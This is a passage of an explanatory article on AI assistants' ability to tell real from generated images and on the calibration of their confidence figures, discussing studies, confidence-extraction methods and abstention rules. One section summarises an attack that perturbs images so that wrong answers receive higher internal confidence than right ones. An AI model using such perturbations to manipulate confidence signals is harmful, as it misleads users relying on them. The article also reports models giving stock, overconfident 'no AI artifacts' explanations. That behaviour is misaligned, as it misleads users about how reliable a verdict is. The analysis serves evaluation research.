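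Even so, this was an improvement on the June models, most of which had a resolution within 2 points of zero. For some it was negative, meaning that they were slightly more confident when wrong. Among the July models, resolution reached 9.3 points for Fable 5 and 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Sol. Fable 5 also had the best Brier score, 0.070, but an observer with the same accuracy on these pictures would have matched that score by always stating 92.4% confidence. Fable 5's higher confidence when it was right improved its score, but its overall underconfidence worsened the score by about as much.

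The study can't show whether people did better on this measure, because they rated their confidence only once, after the last picture, on a five-point scale. People who felt surer tended to have scored higher (a correlation of 0.38), but that compares different people and doesn't show whether each person was surer about the pictures they got right.

### Answers that changed with the examples

For the extra runs, Kim and colleagues replaced the four labelled examples but kept the same instructions. Over six runs, the models changed their answer at least once on an average of 25.7% of the portraits. Fable 5 did so on 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Terra, another of the July models, on 36.7%. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 82.2%, so a single run could have made it look mediocre or fairly good.

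Some of this variation was random. The team repeated the original run on four of the June models 15 days later, using identical examples. Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers, compared with an average of 6.8% when the examples were different, so the examples clearly mattered for this model. GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers with identical examples and 11.4% with new ones, so most of its instability did not come from the examples.

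A model's overall accuracy can stay steady while its answers on individual images change. Two of the weaker models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 Flash, had almost the same balanced accuracy every time but changed their answers on 29% and 32% of the portraits. The changes in one direction balanced those in the other. A user with one photograph gets only one of those answers, and if the model would have answered differently after seeing four other faces, a stated confidence of 95% has little basis.

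### Reasons that followed the verdict

The models gave 3,738 reasons for their verdicts on the portraits, and Kim and colleagues used a language model to sort them by visual cue. The most common cue was over-smoothness, which appeared in 49% of the reasons, followed by skin texture, a too-perfect look, lighting, and a natural or realistic impression.

A model that answers "AI" calls the skin too smooth and one that answers "real" calls the picture natural, so these cues mostly repeat the verdict. Verdicts that mentioned over-smoothness were right 13 points more often than average, but this advantage came entirely from AI-generated portraits. They were right 24 points more often than usual on those, and 78 points less often on real ones. Verdicts that mentioned "natural" or "realistic" showed the reverse pattern.

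A fairer test of a cue compares answers that gave the same verdict. "AI" verdicts that cited over-smoothness were right 12 percentage points more often than those that didn't, and "real" verdicts that mentioned skin texture were right 26 points more often. This suggests that some concrete cues help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. The gain for "natural" was only 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 13, so that word may not help at all.

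Almost none of the reasons expressed any doubt. One of the best June models described an AI-generated portrait as natural and authentic, with 95% confidence. Among the people, 49% ticked a box to say they had relied partly on a feeling.

In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) reached a more positive view of models' reasons, but they tested only whether the cues the models cited were visible in the image. They gave six models 50 real faces and 350 made by seven image generators. GPT-5.2 did best, with an average accuracy of 78.8%. One of the researchers then checked the models' reasons for ten of the pictures and found no invented cues, even where the verdict was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign of genuine forensic reasoning.

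That conclusion goes too far. A cue can be present and still be poor evidence, because real photographs also contain smooth skin and blurred backgrounds. The audit shows that, in one person's opinion, the models described these ten pictures accurately. Kim and colleagues tested whether the features the models described separate real pictures from fakes, and found that the most common ones do so only slightly.

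### Photographs of damage, defects and receipts

Tan and colleagues collected 200 real photographs in ten categories and left out anything that looked staged. GPT-4o described each photograph, including flaws such as poor lighting and clutter, and six image generators each made a picture from every description, for a total of 1,200 synthetic pictures. The team kept the first usable picture each time instead of choosing the best.

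GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B judged all 1,400 pictures without seeing any labelled examples. The 136 human participants, who had no forensic training, each judged 20 pictures, half of them real. Both the models and the people rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and could answer "unsure", though the models hardly ever did.

Not one model called a real photograph synthetic, in 800 verdicts. But they also missed most of the fakes, catching between 32% (GPT-5.1) and 58% (Gemini 3 Flash). Detection depended mainly on which generator had made the picture:

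| Generator | Caught by people | Caught by the four models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |

People appear to do much better than the models on the hard generators, but they also judged 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic. They flagged 48.5% of the fakes, so they did only slightly better than guessing. They did worst on receipts, judging 51% of the real ones synthetic, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper.

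Three dedicated detectors did worse than the models. One caught none of the 1,200 fakes, and the best caught 9.2%. Two of them are years old, and lower cut-offs might have helped all three, so these results are weak evidence of how well current commercial detectors perform.

Other tests confirm that newer generators are hard for models. Salamon and colleagues showed each model a real face next to a fake and asked which was AI-generated, so guessing would have been right half the time. With fakes from Gemini 3, GPT-4o was right 26% of the time and Gemini 2.5 21%. A general bias towards answering "real" can't explain this, because the models had to choose one of the two pictures as the fake. Something about the generated faces evidently made these models take them for the real ones more often than not.

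### Were the people really better calibrated?

Tan and colleagues report a calibration error (ECE) of 0.20 for people and between 0.32 and 0.54 for the models, and conclude that the models' confidence is much less trustworthy. But half the pictures shown to people were synthetic, compared with six-sevenths of those shown to the models. A model that leans towards answering "real" will do badly on a mostly synthetic set, regardless of how well it can distinguish real pictures from synthetic ones.

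GPT-5.1 was right on all the real photographs but only 32.2% of the synthetic images. Its accuracy was 41.9% on the test set, which was mostly synthetic, but would be 66.1% on an even mix. People scored 64.8%. On the even mix, which is the fairer measure, GPT-5.1 was slightly better than people, and both Gemini models were better than people by more than 10 points.

The same correction works for expected calibration error (ECE). If an observer is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. GPT-5.1's ECE of 0.54 and accuracy of 0.419 therefore imply an average confidence of about 0.96, which fits the ratings it gave. Subtracting its balanced accuracy of 0.661 instead reduces the gap to about 0.30.

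| | Reported ECE | Accuracy on the set used | Balanced accuracy | Approximate gap on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 41.9% | 66.1% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.54 | 42.1% | 66.2% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.32 | 63.8% | 78.9% | 0.17 |
| People | 0.20 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 0.20 |

So the uneven mix accounts for nearly half of GPT-5.1's calibration error. GPT-5.1 and Qwen were still clearly more overconfident than people, but Gemini 3 Flash seems to have been about as well calibrated as people were. The corrected figures are approximate because they assume a model was equally confident about real and synthetic pictures. If Gemini 3 Flash gave every real photograph the top rating, its gap would be nearly 0.19. ECE can also be larger than the average gap, though never smaller.

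The confidence scale adds some uncertainty to these results. Tan and colleagues convert a rating of 7 to 100% and a rating of 1 to 50%. They told people that 7 meant "completely certain" but told the models that it meant "very certain", which could reasonably mean 90%. That difference is too small to explain the overconfidence of GPT-5.1, which was right on only 29% of the pictures where it answered 7, but it could account for several points of the difference between Gemini 3 Flash and a well-calibrated observer.

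More worryingly, the models' accuracy fell as their confidence rose. Gemini 3 Pro was right 91% of the time at a confidence rating of 6 and 51% at 7. Qwen's accuracy fell from 66% to 21%, and GPT-5.1's from 65% at 5 to 29% at 7. People's accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at 7.

The uneven mix could also have produced some of this. No model made a false alarm, so every "synthetic" verdict was right and every mistake was a fake that a model called real. If a model gives its highest confidence to "real" verdicts, a set made up mostly of fakes will make those ratings look less accurate than an even mix would. Counting each real photograph six times imitates an even mix. The result depends on how many of the 200 real photographs got a confidence rating of 7, but the published accuracies set limits. Gemini 3 Pro would have been right at most 75% of the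 time at 7 and at least 91% at 6. Qwen would have been right at most about 61% of the time at 7 and at least about 75% at 6. So for these two models, higher confidence would still go with lower accuracy on an even mix, although the drop would be smaller than it appears. For GPT-5.1 the drop might disappear, because its accuracy at 7 could have been as high as 69%.

Tan and colleagues also found that the models' answers contained more information than their confidence alone suggests. They combined each verdict and its confidence rating into a single score for how synthetic a picture looked, then checked how often a synthetic picture scored higher than a real one. The figure was 81% for Gemini 3 Flash, 78% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for Qwen, compared with 69% for people. Because this measure doesn't depend on the proportion of synthetic pictures in the test, it is the study's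 best evidence that three of the four models could tell the pictures apart better than people could. A picture judged "real" with a confidence of 6 was more likely to be synthetic than one judged "real" with a 7, but a user who saw only "real, 6 out of 7" would have had little reason to suspect this.

### Asking a second model

The four models tended to fail on the same pictures, so a user who doubts one assistant may not get much help from another. Tan and colleagues measured how closely the models matched in which pictures they got right, and report correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. All four models missed 38.8% of the synthetic pictures. If each had caught 44% independently of the others, all four would have missed the same picture only 9.9% of the time.

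That comparison exaggerates how alike the models are, because it treats every fake as equally hard to detect. Nearly every model catches pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus, but almost none catch those from Gemini 3 Pro Image. If the models' errors were independent within each generator, all four would miss the same fake 29% of the time, which is the product of their miss rates for each generator, averaged over the six generators. Most of the shared failure therefore comes from a few generators whose fakes are hard for every model to detect, and a smaller part comes from individual pictures that all the models miss.

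This makes little practical difference to a user. If the picture came from one of the hard generators, a second assistant will probably also call it real, so its agreement adds almost no evidence that the picture is real. People's mistakes were less similar to the models' mistakes than the models' were to each other, though the low correlations are partly due to noise, because each picture had fewer than three human judgements on average. Most of the people and most of the models were wrong on 15.2% of the pictures.

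### "No AI artifacts"

Tan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the explanations that the models and people gave for their verdicts on the evidence photographs. When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96% of its explanations consisted of stock phrases such as "no AI artifacts visible" or "textures look natural". The share was 79% for Qwen, 45% for each Gemini model and 14% for people.

A model's report that it sees nothing wrong with a picture is stronger evidence that the picture is real if the model usually notices fakes. All four models accepted every real photograph, but they also accepted 94% of the fakes from Gemini 3 Pro Image. If that is the suspected generator, a "real" verdict multiplies the odds that the picture is authentic by only about 1.06 (1/0.94). The models accepted just 2.4% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus, so the same verdict multiplies the odds by about 40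 if that is the suspected generator. Users don't usually know which generator to suspect, and someone who wants to deceive them is unlikely to choose one whose pictures are easily detected. Finding no artefacts can't justify near-certainty unless the model would have found them in the best current fakes.

One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with a confidence of 6 or 7, and GPT-5.1's answer mentioned the natural textures and lighting. A human participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt toast like that. The models' descriptions were accurate enough, but they did not address whether anyone would have a reason to make or photograph this meal.

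Models also make confident mistakes like this on images other than photographs of objects. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-made visual misinformation, gives examples of models calling generated screenshots, documents and broadcast scenes real with high confidence.

### Why models lean towards "AI" in one test and "real" in another

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 labelled many real portraits as AI, while all four models in the evidence study leaned strongly towards "real". This is partly because they are different models. Several others in the portrait study also leaned towards "real", including Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.4 and, more mildly, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Fable 5 nor Opus 4.8 was tested on the evidence photographs, so we don't know whether they would have been as suspicious of those.

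But the choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL-235B was tested in both studies. On the portraits it had a d′ of 2.42 and a balanced accuracy of 87.1%. On the evidence photographs its balanced accuracy was only 66.2%, yet its d′, calculated with the same half-case correction, was about 2.35. Its criterion there was about +1.6, and with a criterion that high it couldn't have reached 87.1% on the portraits. So most of the difference in accuracy seems to come from a shift in its criterion. The d′ of 2.35 is rough, though, because Qwen had no false alarms on the evidence photographs, which makes the value depend heavily on the correction.

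The labelled examples may explain some of the shift. Kim and colleagues told the models that they were taking part in an AI-detection benchmark and first showed them two real and two AI-generated portraits. These examples could lead a model to call more pictures fake, both because half of them were fake and because they show what fakes look like. Tan and colleagues gave no examples, which is closer to what happens when someone uploads a picture to an assistant. No one has yet tested both sets of pictures with and without examples, which would show how much of the shift the examples cause.

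The kind of picture probably matters too. Portraits tend to be posed and well lit, and models often treat polish as a sign of AI. *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 100 images in mid-2025. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each accepted all ten ordinary real faces, but only seven, five and two, respectively, of ten real studio portraits. The evidence photographs had clutter, blur and bad lighting, and the generators had instructions to imitate these flaws, so a model that looks for excessive smoothness will find little sign of AI in a generated picture of a torn bumper.

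Finally, more convincing fakes shift the criterion, c, towards "real" even if a model does not change how it decides. Their bell curve moves closer to that of real photographs, and the midpoint from which c is measured moves with it, so the same cut-off is further to the "real" side. Based on the four models' average detection rates on the evidence photographs, c is about +0.4 for fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus and about +2.2 for fakes from Gemini 3 Pro Image, although the models judged the same real photographs under the same instructions in both cases. A single value of c therefore describes a model together with a particular set of fakes, and it would be unwise to correct an assistant's answers by assuming that it always leans the same way.

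### Newer models

By December 2026 many people were using assistants built on newer models than any in these tests. In Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which judged the evidence photographs, is dated November 2025, and the card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated October 2026. There appears to be no published authenticity test of Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Developers' safety reports don't necessarily fill the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and its vision section measures whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that include images, not whether it can tell real images from fake ones. It is also risky to guess how the newer models would do, because results changed quickly between June and July 2026. In four weeks, the best balanced accuracy on the portraits rose by almost six points,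 and one of the two new leaders leaned towards "AI" and the other towards "real".

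## How an assistant produces a confidence figure

When an assistant's answer gives 95% confidence that a portrait is real, the model generated that figure as text, just like the rest of the answer. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the surrounding software picks one. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher settings make the choice more random. There are three common ways to get a confidence figure from this process, and they can give different figures for the same picture.

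### Three figures for one photograph

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a dented car door and asks whether it is real.

The simplest method is to prompt the model for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The model might write "AI-generated" and then "90". It doesn't look up how often it has been right about similar pictures, but the number isn't necessarily arbitrary. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that a confidence signal forms inside language models while they are answering, is stored just after the answer, and feeds into the number when the model writes it. The stored signal also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

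Someone who runs the model can instead read the probability of the answer word. Pirogov (2025), in *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors*, gives a worked example with the question "Is this photo real?" The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.12 and "Yes" 0.08, which makes 0.20 for real. It gives "no" 0.55 and "No" 0.10, which makes 0.65 for fake. The confidence that the photo is fake is then

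0.65 / (0.65 + 0.20) = 76%

The remaining 0.15 belongs to every other possible first word. The calculation drops it, including any part that would have begun "I can't tell".

The third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. With the temperature above zero, ten runs might produce "AI-generated" eight times and "real" twice, for a confidence of 80% in "AI-generated".

| Method | Figure for the car door (invented, except Pirogov's 76%) | Can a chat user get it? |
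|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | 90% | Yes |
| Read the answer word's probability | 76% | No |
| Ask ten times and count | 80% | Yes, with some effort |

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) write in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* that token probabilities are unavailable for closed models. A chat user can repeat the question in a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. If the assistant searches the web, its answers may also differ because the searches returned different pages.

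A model's repeated answers can agree closely even when they are wrong. When Kim and colleagues reran their portrait test with identical prompts at temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated at least 21 of its roughly 24 mistakes. GPT-5.5 changed more of its answers, so repetition might have exposed more of its errors. A higher temperature would probably make both models' answers vary more, but repetition would still not expose a good fake that a model consistently mistakes for a photograph.

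### Stated and internal confidence on degraded photographs

In July 2026, Ferdous compared two models' stated confidence with their internal confidence, the average probability a model assigned to the tokens in its answer. The models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, have about two billion parameters each and are small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Ferdous tested both on 100 food photographs, with four options for the dish in each. Every photograph was shown clean and in 18 degraded versions, covering six kinds of damage at three strengths, for a total of 1,900 answers per model.

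On clean photographs, Qwen's internal confidence had an error-detection AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.49 for its stated confidence. This large gap depends on a single mistake, because Qwen got 99 of the 100 dishes right. The 0.92 means that about 91 of the 99 right answers had higher internal confidence than the wrong one. If internal confidence were unrelated to correctness, the wrong answer would still rank that low about 9% of the time. Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions, but Qwen made only one mistake in each of them.

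The harsher conditions are better evidence because they produced more mistakes:

| Condition (Qwen2-VL-2B) | Mistakes per 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrunk and re-enlarged | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence did much better than stated confidence under blur, shrinking and glare. These conditions use the same 100 photographs, so some mistakes may be repeats, but the pattern is fairly convincing for this model. Neither signal was much use in the very dark photographs, where stated confidence barely fell and internal confidence fell by less than 6 percentage points.

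Ferdous could not include SmolVLM in the comparison because it stated a confidence number in only one of 15 trial attempts. Its internal confidence had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96, and in several conditions Ferdous could not distinguish it from chance. The comparison of stated and internal confidence therefore comes from one model and one prompt. That prompt included a sample reply with "Confidence: 85", which may have led Qwen to give a similar number nearly every time.

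### Larger models and longer answers

Small text models have a similar problem. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence in over 90% of cases, whether they were right or wrong, even though their internal states contained some information about which answers were correct.

Seifi and colleagues provide a better test of how far the result extends. They compared confidence signals in 12 open VLMs, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, on five sets of general visual questions. One signal was entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Another was the probability the model gave to "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. The table gives the average error-detection AUROC for answers of different lengths, and the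 computation required relative to answering once.

| Signal | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1× |
| Highest token entropy, from the answer itself | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1× |
| Highest token entropy, from an extra run at higher temperature | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 2× |
| Probability of "True" | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2× |
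| Similarity in meaning of ten sampled answers | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 11× |

For short answers, the results point the same way as Ferdous's, but the advantage is much smaller. Entropy read from the answer itself was barely better than a stated number, and the large improvement required an extra run at a higher temperature. For long answers, token entropy did slightly worse than the stated number, which matters because assistants usually reply in a paragraph, where most tokens have little to do with the verdict. A developer would do better to ask for a one-word verdict and read its probability, or to use the true-or-false check, which became more reliable as models got larger.

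None of these were authenticity questions. On authenticity questions, higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy for several of the models that Tan and colleagues tested, but the best July models in the portrait study gave noticeably higher confidence when they were right than when they were wrong. A result from a two-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't show that every assistant's stated percentage is worthless. Ferdous's experiment could be repeated on authenticity questions with the leading closed models, but outsiders would generally need the developers to supply the token probabilities.

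### The same answer with a different confidence

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether a model's answer determines its confidence. The researchers used the same model, with identical wording for the question and answer, and made small changes to the image. They tested four open vision-language models on three sets of general visual questions, with 1,000 answers for each combination of model and question set, half of them right.

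On the original images, the typical internal confidence signal had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.83. After the changes, the AUROC was 0.09 or lower in every combination, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. A system that showed users only high-confidence answers would then have shown mostly wrong ones. In one test, the accuracy of the answers it accepted fell from 74% to 18%.

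This was a deliberate attack by someone who had full access to the model and knew which answers were right. An attacker who didn't know the answers could still push two of the signals below chance. But the changes did not carry over from one model to another, and stated confidence was not among the main results, so the paper does not show that an attacker could manipulate the percentage in a ChatGPT or Gemini reply this way.

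It does show that an assistant can give two nearly identical files the same answer in the same words with very different internal confidence. This is more worrying for authenticity than for most visual questions, because the person who makes a fake also chooses the file that people will check. However, results on the original images show that these confidence signals can be quite informative when nobody has tampered with them.

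Confidence can also change without an attacker. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five text models fixed and changed only the text placed before them. The answer's tokens had an average probability of 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC of this probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of the stated confidence was 0.70 in both cases. Which of the two measures looked better therefore depended on the preceding text.

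A report that an assistant was "90% sure" needs to include the model, the file, the full prompt and how the figure was obtained. Even then, readers can't treat the figure as a probability until someone has checked the calibration of figures obtained in the same way.

### Training separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A model can reach a wrong verdict by misreading the picture or by reasoning badly from a correct description of it. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains a model to describe what it sees, then reason to an answer, and give each part its own confidence score from 0 to 10. For the car door, the visual score might apply to "the dent has no shadow" and the reasoning score to the step from there to "AI-generated".

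The method combines the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a harmonic mean:

overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary average, so one weak part lowers the result considerably. During training, the model receives a reward for a right answer and a penalty equal to the squared gap between its overall confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score.

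Training the visual score is harder because nobody has labelled which descriptions are right. The method hides 80% of the image and measures how much the model's probabilities for the description change. If they hardly change, the description probably did not depend on the image. The method combines the size of this change with the model's uncertainty about each word, and trains the visual score to match the result.

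On 13 sets of visual reasoning questions, training reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's average calibration error (ECE) from 0.421 to 0.098. An earlier training method with a single confidence score reached 0.167. Splitting the score without training the visual part reached almost the same figure, 0.164, so the new visual training accounts for most of the remaining improvement. When Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from one set of questions, the original model still stated 70% confidence on average, while the trained model stated 22%.

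*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious weakness in the same trained model. The researchers replaced parts of the model's written work and checked whether its confidence changed. Replacing the visual description left confidence almost unchanged in 82–90% of cases, compared with about 40% before training. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the share rose less, from 64–73% before training to 70–79% after.

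Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable, since the model still had access to the image and didn't have to rely on its written description. But replacing the trained 4-billion-parameter model's answer also made almost no difference to its confidence in 78–89% of cases, even though confidence in an answer should depend on what the answer is. The trained model may have learned which kinds of question it usually gets right, which would lower its average calibration error without helping it recognise a mistake in a particular case.

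Neither paper tested authenticity judgments. Xiao and colleagues used mainly mathematics, geometry and general reasoning tasks, and Yang and colleagues mostly did the same. Models often describe a picture accurately and then draw the wrong conclusion about whether it is real. A better visual score might not reveal that mistake, which would have to show up in the reasoning score.

*Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) uses related training that rewards a model for being more confident about an original image than about a degraded copy. The training addresses general visual perception and calculates confidence from token probabilities, so it might not improve a number that the model states in its reply.

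### Prompts that direct attention to artefacts

Kachwala, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Guided Thinking for zero-shot detection of AI-generated images*, asked three open vision-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters whether images were real or AI-generated. The set had 28,420 images, including fakes from 16 generators. In the main experiment, they used prefilling, which means they wrote the opening of the model's reply, "Let's examine the style and the synthesis artifacts", and the model continued from there.

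The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL on smaller samples of the three image collections. The score is macro F1, which averages performance on real and AI-generated images and has a maximum of 100.

| Where the phrase went | D3 (varied web images) | DF40 (faces) | GenImage (objects and animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| In the user's question | 49.7 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| At the start of the model's reply | 53.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 |

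The phrase helped much less when it was part of the question, which is generally the only place a chat user can put it. The wording also mattered. "Let's examine the flaws" produced the best result on D3, at 58.3, but scored 40.0 on DF40, worse than using no phrase.

Some of the improvement may come from models becoming more willing to answer "AI", because mentioning "the synthesis artifacts" suggests that there are some to find. Kachwala and colleagues report that the phrase helped models catch more fakes from every generator, but a user would also need to know how many more real photographs they called fake. Macro F1 takes false alarms into account but does not separate them from missed fakes.

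The effect on confidence was mixed. Kachwala and colleagues stopped the replies at several points, asked for a final answer, and recorded the probability of the answer's tokens. Without the phrase, Qwen's confidence was above 85% before it had written any analysis, though its detection was poor. With a prefilled opening, its confidence fell early in the reply while its detection improved, then rose again by the end. LLaVA followed a similar pattern on two of the three collections, and Llama showed no clear pattern. The models never stated a percentage, so these results can't show whether such a phrase would make the percentage an assistant states more accurate.

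## When "I cannot tell" is the right answer

When the evidence doesn't settle whether an image or video is real, an assistant can abstain (decline to give a verdict) instead of giving a verdict with a low confidence figure. This makes sense when a wrong verdict would probably do more harm than no verdict. People confuse abstentions with several other replies that sound similar.

### Four replies that sound alike

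Suppose someone uploads a photo of a flooded street and asks whether it is real. None of these replies is a firm answer, but each gives the user different information:

| Reply | Type | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| "It's probably AI-generated, but I can't be certain." | Hedged verdict | A fake is more likely than not |
| "I found no watermark and no visible signs of AI." | Report that a check found nothing | Little, unless the check usually catches fakes |
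| "I have no tool for checking this kind of file." | Admission of inability | Nothing about the picture, but another tool might help |
| "What I found fits a real photo and a fake about equally well." | Judgment that the evidence can't settle the matter | The evidence so far favours neither answer |

Only the last reply is an abstention. Readers can easily take a report that a check found nothing to mean that the image or video is real. AI labels on news posts can have a similar effect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labels on AI-generated images became more likely to believe misleading posts with unlabelled, human-made images. The missing label correctly implied that the image was not AI-generated, but it had no bearing on whether the post was true.

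Readers can also mistake an assistant's admission that it can't tell for a judgment about the evidence. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, had ChatGPT 3.5 check 40 political headlines and classed many of its replies as "unsure". These replies often included a phrase like "I don't have any information on whether this has happened", which describes the limits of the model's information. A person with a search engine could have found out whether many of those headlines were true.

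### A decision rule from three costs

Whether to abstain depends on the probability p that the picture is fake and on three costs. As an invented example, suppose that calling a fake real costs 4, calling a real picture fake costs 10, abstaining costs 1 and a correct verdict costs nothing. The expected costs are:

- say "fake": 10 × (1 − p)
- say "real": 4 × p
- abstain: 1

Saying "fake" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 0.9. Saying "real" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 4p is less than 1, which means p is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.9, the assistant should abstain.

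Suppose calling a fake real does harm M, calling a real picture fake does harm F, and abstaining does harm A. The assistant should say "fake" when p, the probability that the picture is fake, is above 1 − A/F, say "real" when p is below A/M, and abstain in between. If A is too large, these limits cross and abstaining is never the best choice. With M = 4 and F = 10, that happens once A reaches about 2.9.

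The rule can be applied to the checker that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real pictures. When one picture in twenty is fake, only 32% of its "AI" verdicts are right, which is in the range for abstaining. For 1,000 pictures, the totals are:

| Policy | Real pictures called fake | Fakes called real | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the checker's verdict | 95 | 5 | 0 | 970 |
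| Call every picture real | 0 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Abstain when the checker says "AI", otherwise say "real" | 0 | 5 | 140 | 160 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Abstaining on the pictures the checker flags is the best policy, but only slightly better than ignoring the checker. Repeating all of the checker's verdicts is almost as bad as never answering.

The costs depend on who is asking. Someone whose new online acquaintance wants money may lose far more by trusting a fake than by doubting a real photo. If the costs of 4 and 10 are swapped, the assistant should say "real" only when p is below 0.1, and can say "fake" once p is above 0.75. Because an assistant rarely knows these costs, a well-calibrated percentage can be more useful than "I can't tell". Users can apply their own limits to it.

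The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gives two requirements for a confidence score. A stricter threshold should reliably reduce errors, and confidence should fall when the evidence gets worse. Not every model meets both requirements. Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate when it was most confident, and Ferdous's small model stayed confident about very dark photographs.

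A developer can also put a scoring rule in the prompt. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". At confidence c, answering earns 2c − 1 points on average, so it beats "I don't know" only when c is above 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence figure and listed some principles of honesty. Without these instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of factual text questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With them, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. That is a clear improvement, but a calibrated model that maximized its expected score would have been wrong in at most 30% of its answers.

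Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had erratic effects, perhaps because the instruction didn't specify how uncertain they had to be. With this instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, answered 0.2%.

### How rarely models abstain about authenticity

In Tan and colleagues' study of evidence photographs, the models answered "unsure" in 9 of 5,600 replies (0.16%). People did so in 146 of 2,720 judgments (5.4%).

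All nine of the models' abstentions came from GPT-5.1 and were on synthetic pictures, while 94 of the 146 human abstentions were on real ones. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that models tend to abstain on synthetic pictures and people on real ones. The evidence about the models is weak, though. Six-sevenths of the pictures they saw were synthetic, so nine random abstentions would all be on synthetic pictures about a quarter of the time. The evidence about people is stronger because they saw equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures, and abstained on 6.9% of the real ones and 3.8% of the synthetic ones.

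If half the pictures were fake, the models should have abstained far more often under the invented penalties. They accepted every real photograph but also, on average, 56% of the fakes, so a "real" verdict would have a 36% chance of being wrong. But an assistant that abstained instead of answering "real" would never confirm a genuine photograph, which would be little help to someone with an honest insurance claim. If one picture in five were fake, the chance of error would fall to 12%, and "real" would be the better answer.

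### When image, sound and text conflict or are not enough

Several groups published tests of abstention in 2026. The tests below show whether models can recognise that they lack the evidence to answer, though none is about authenticity.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs of questions about videos. In one version the answer is visible. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question makes no sense or asks for something the video can't show. The score rewards right answers and selective abstention:

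score = accuracy × (abstention rate when unanswerable − abstention rate when answerable)

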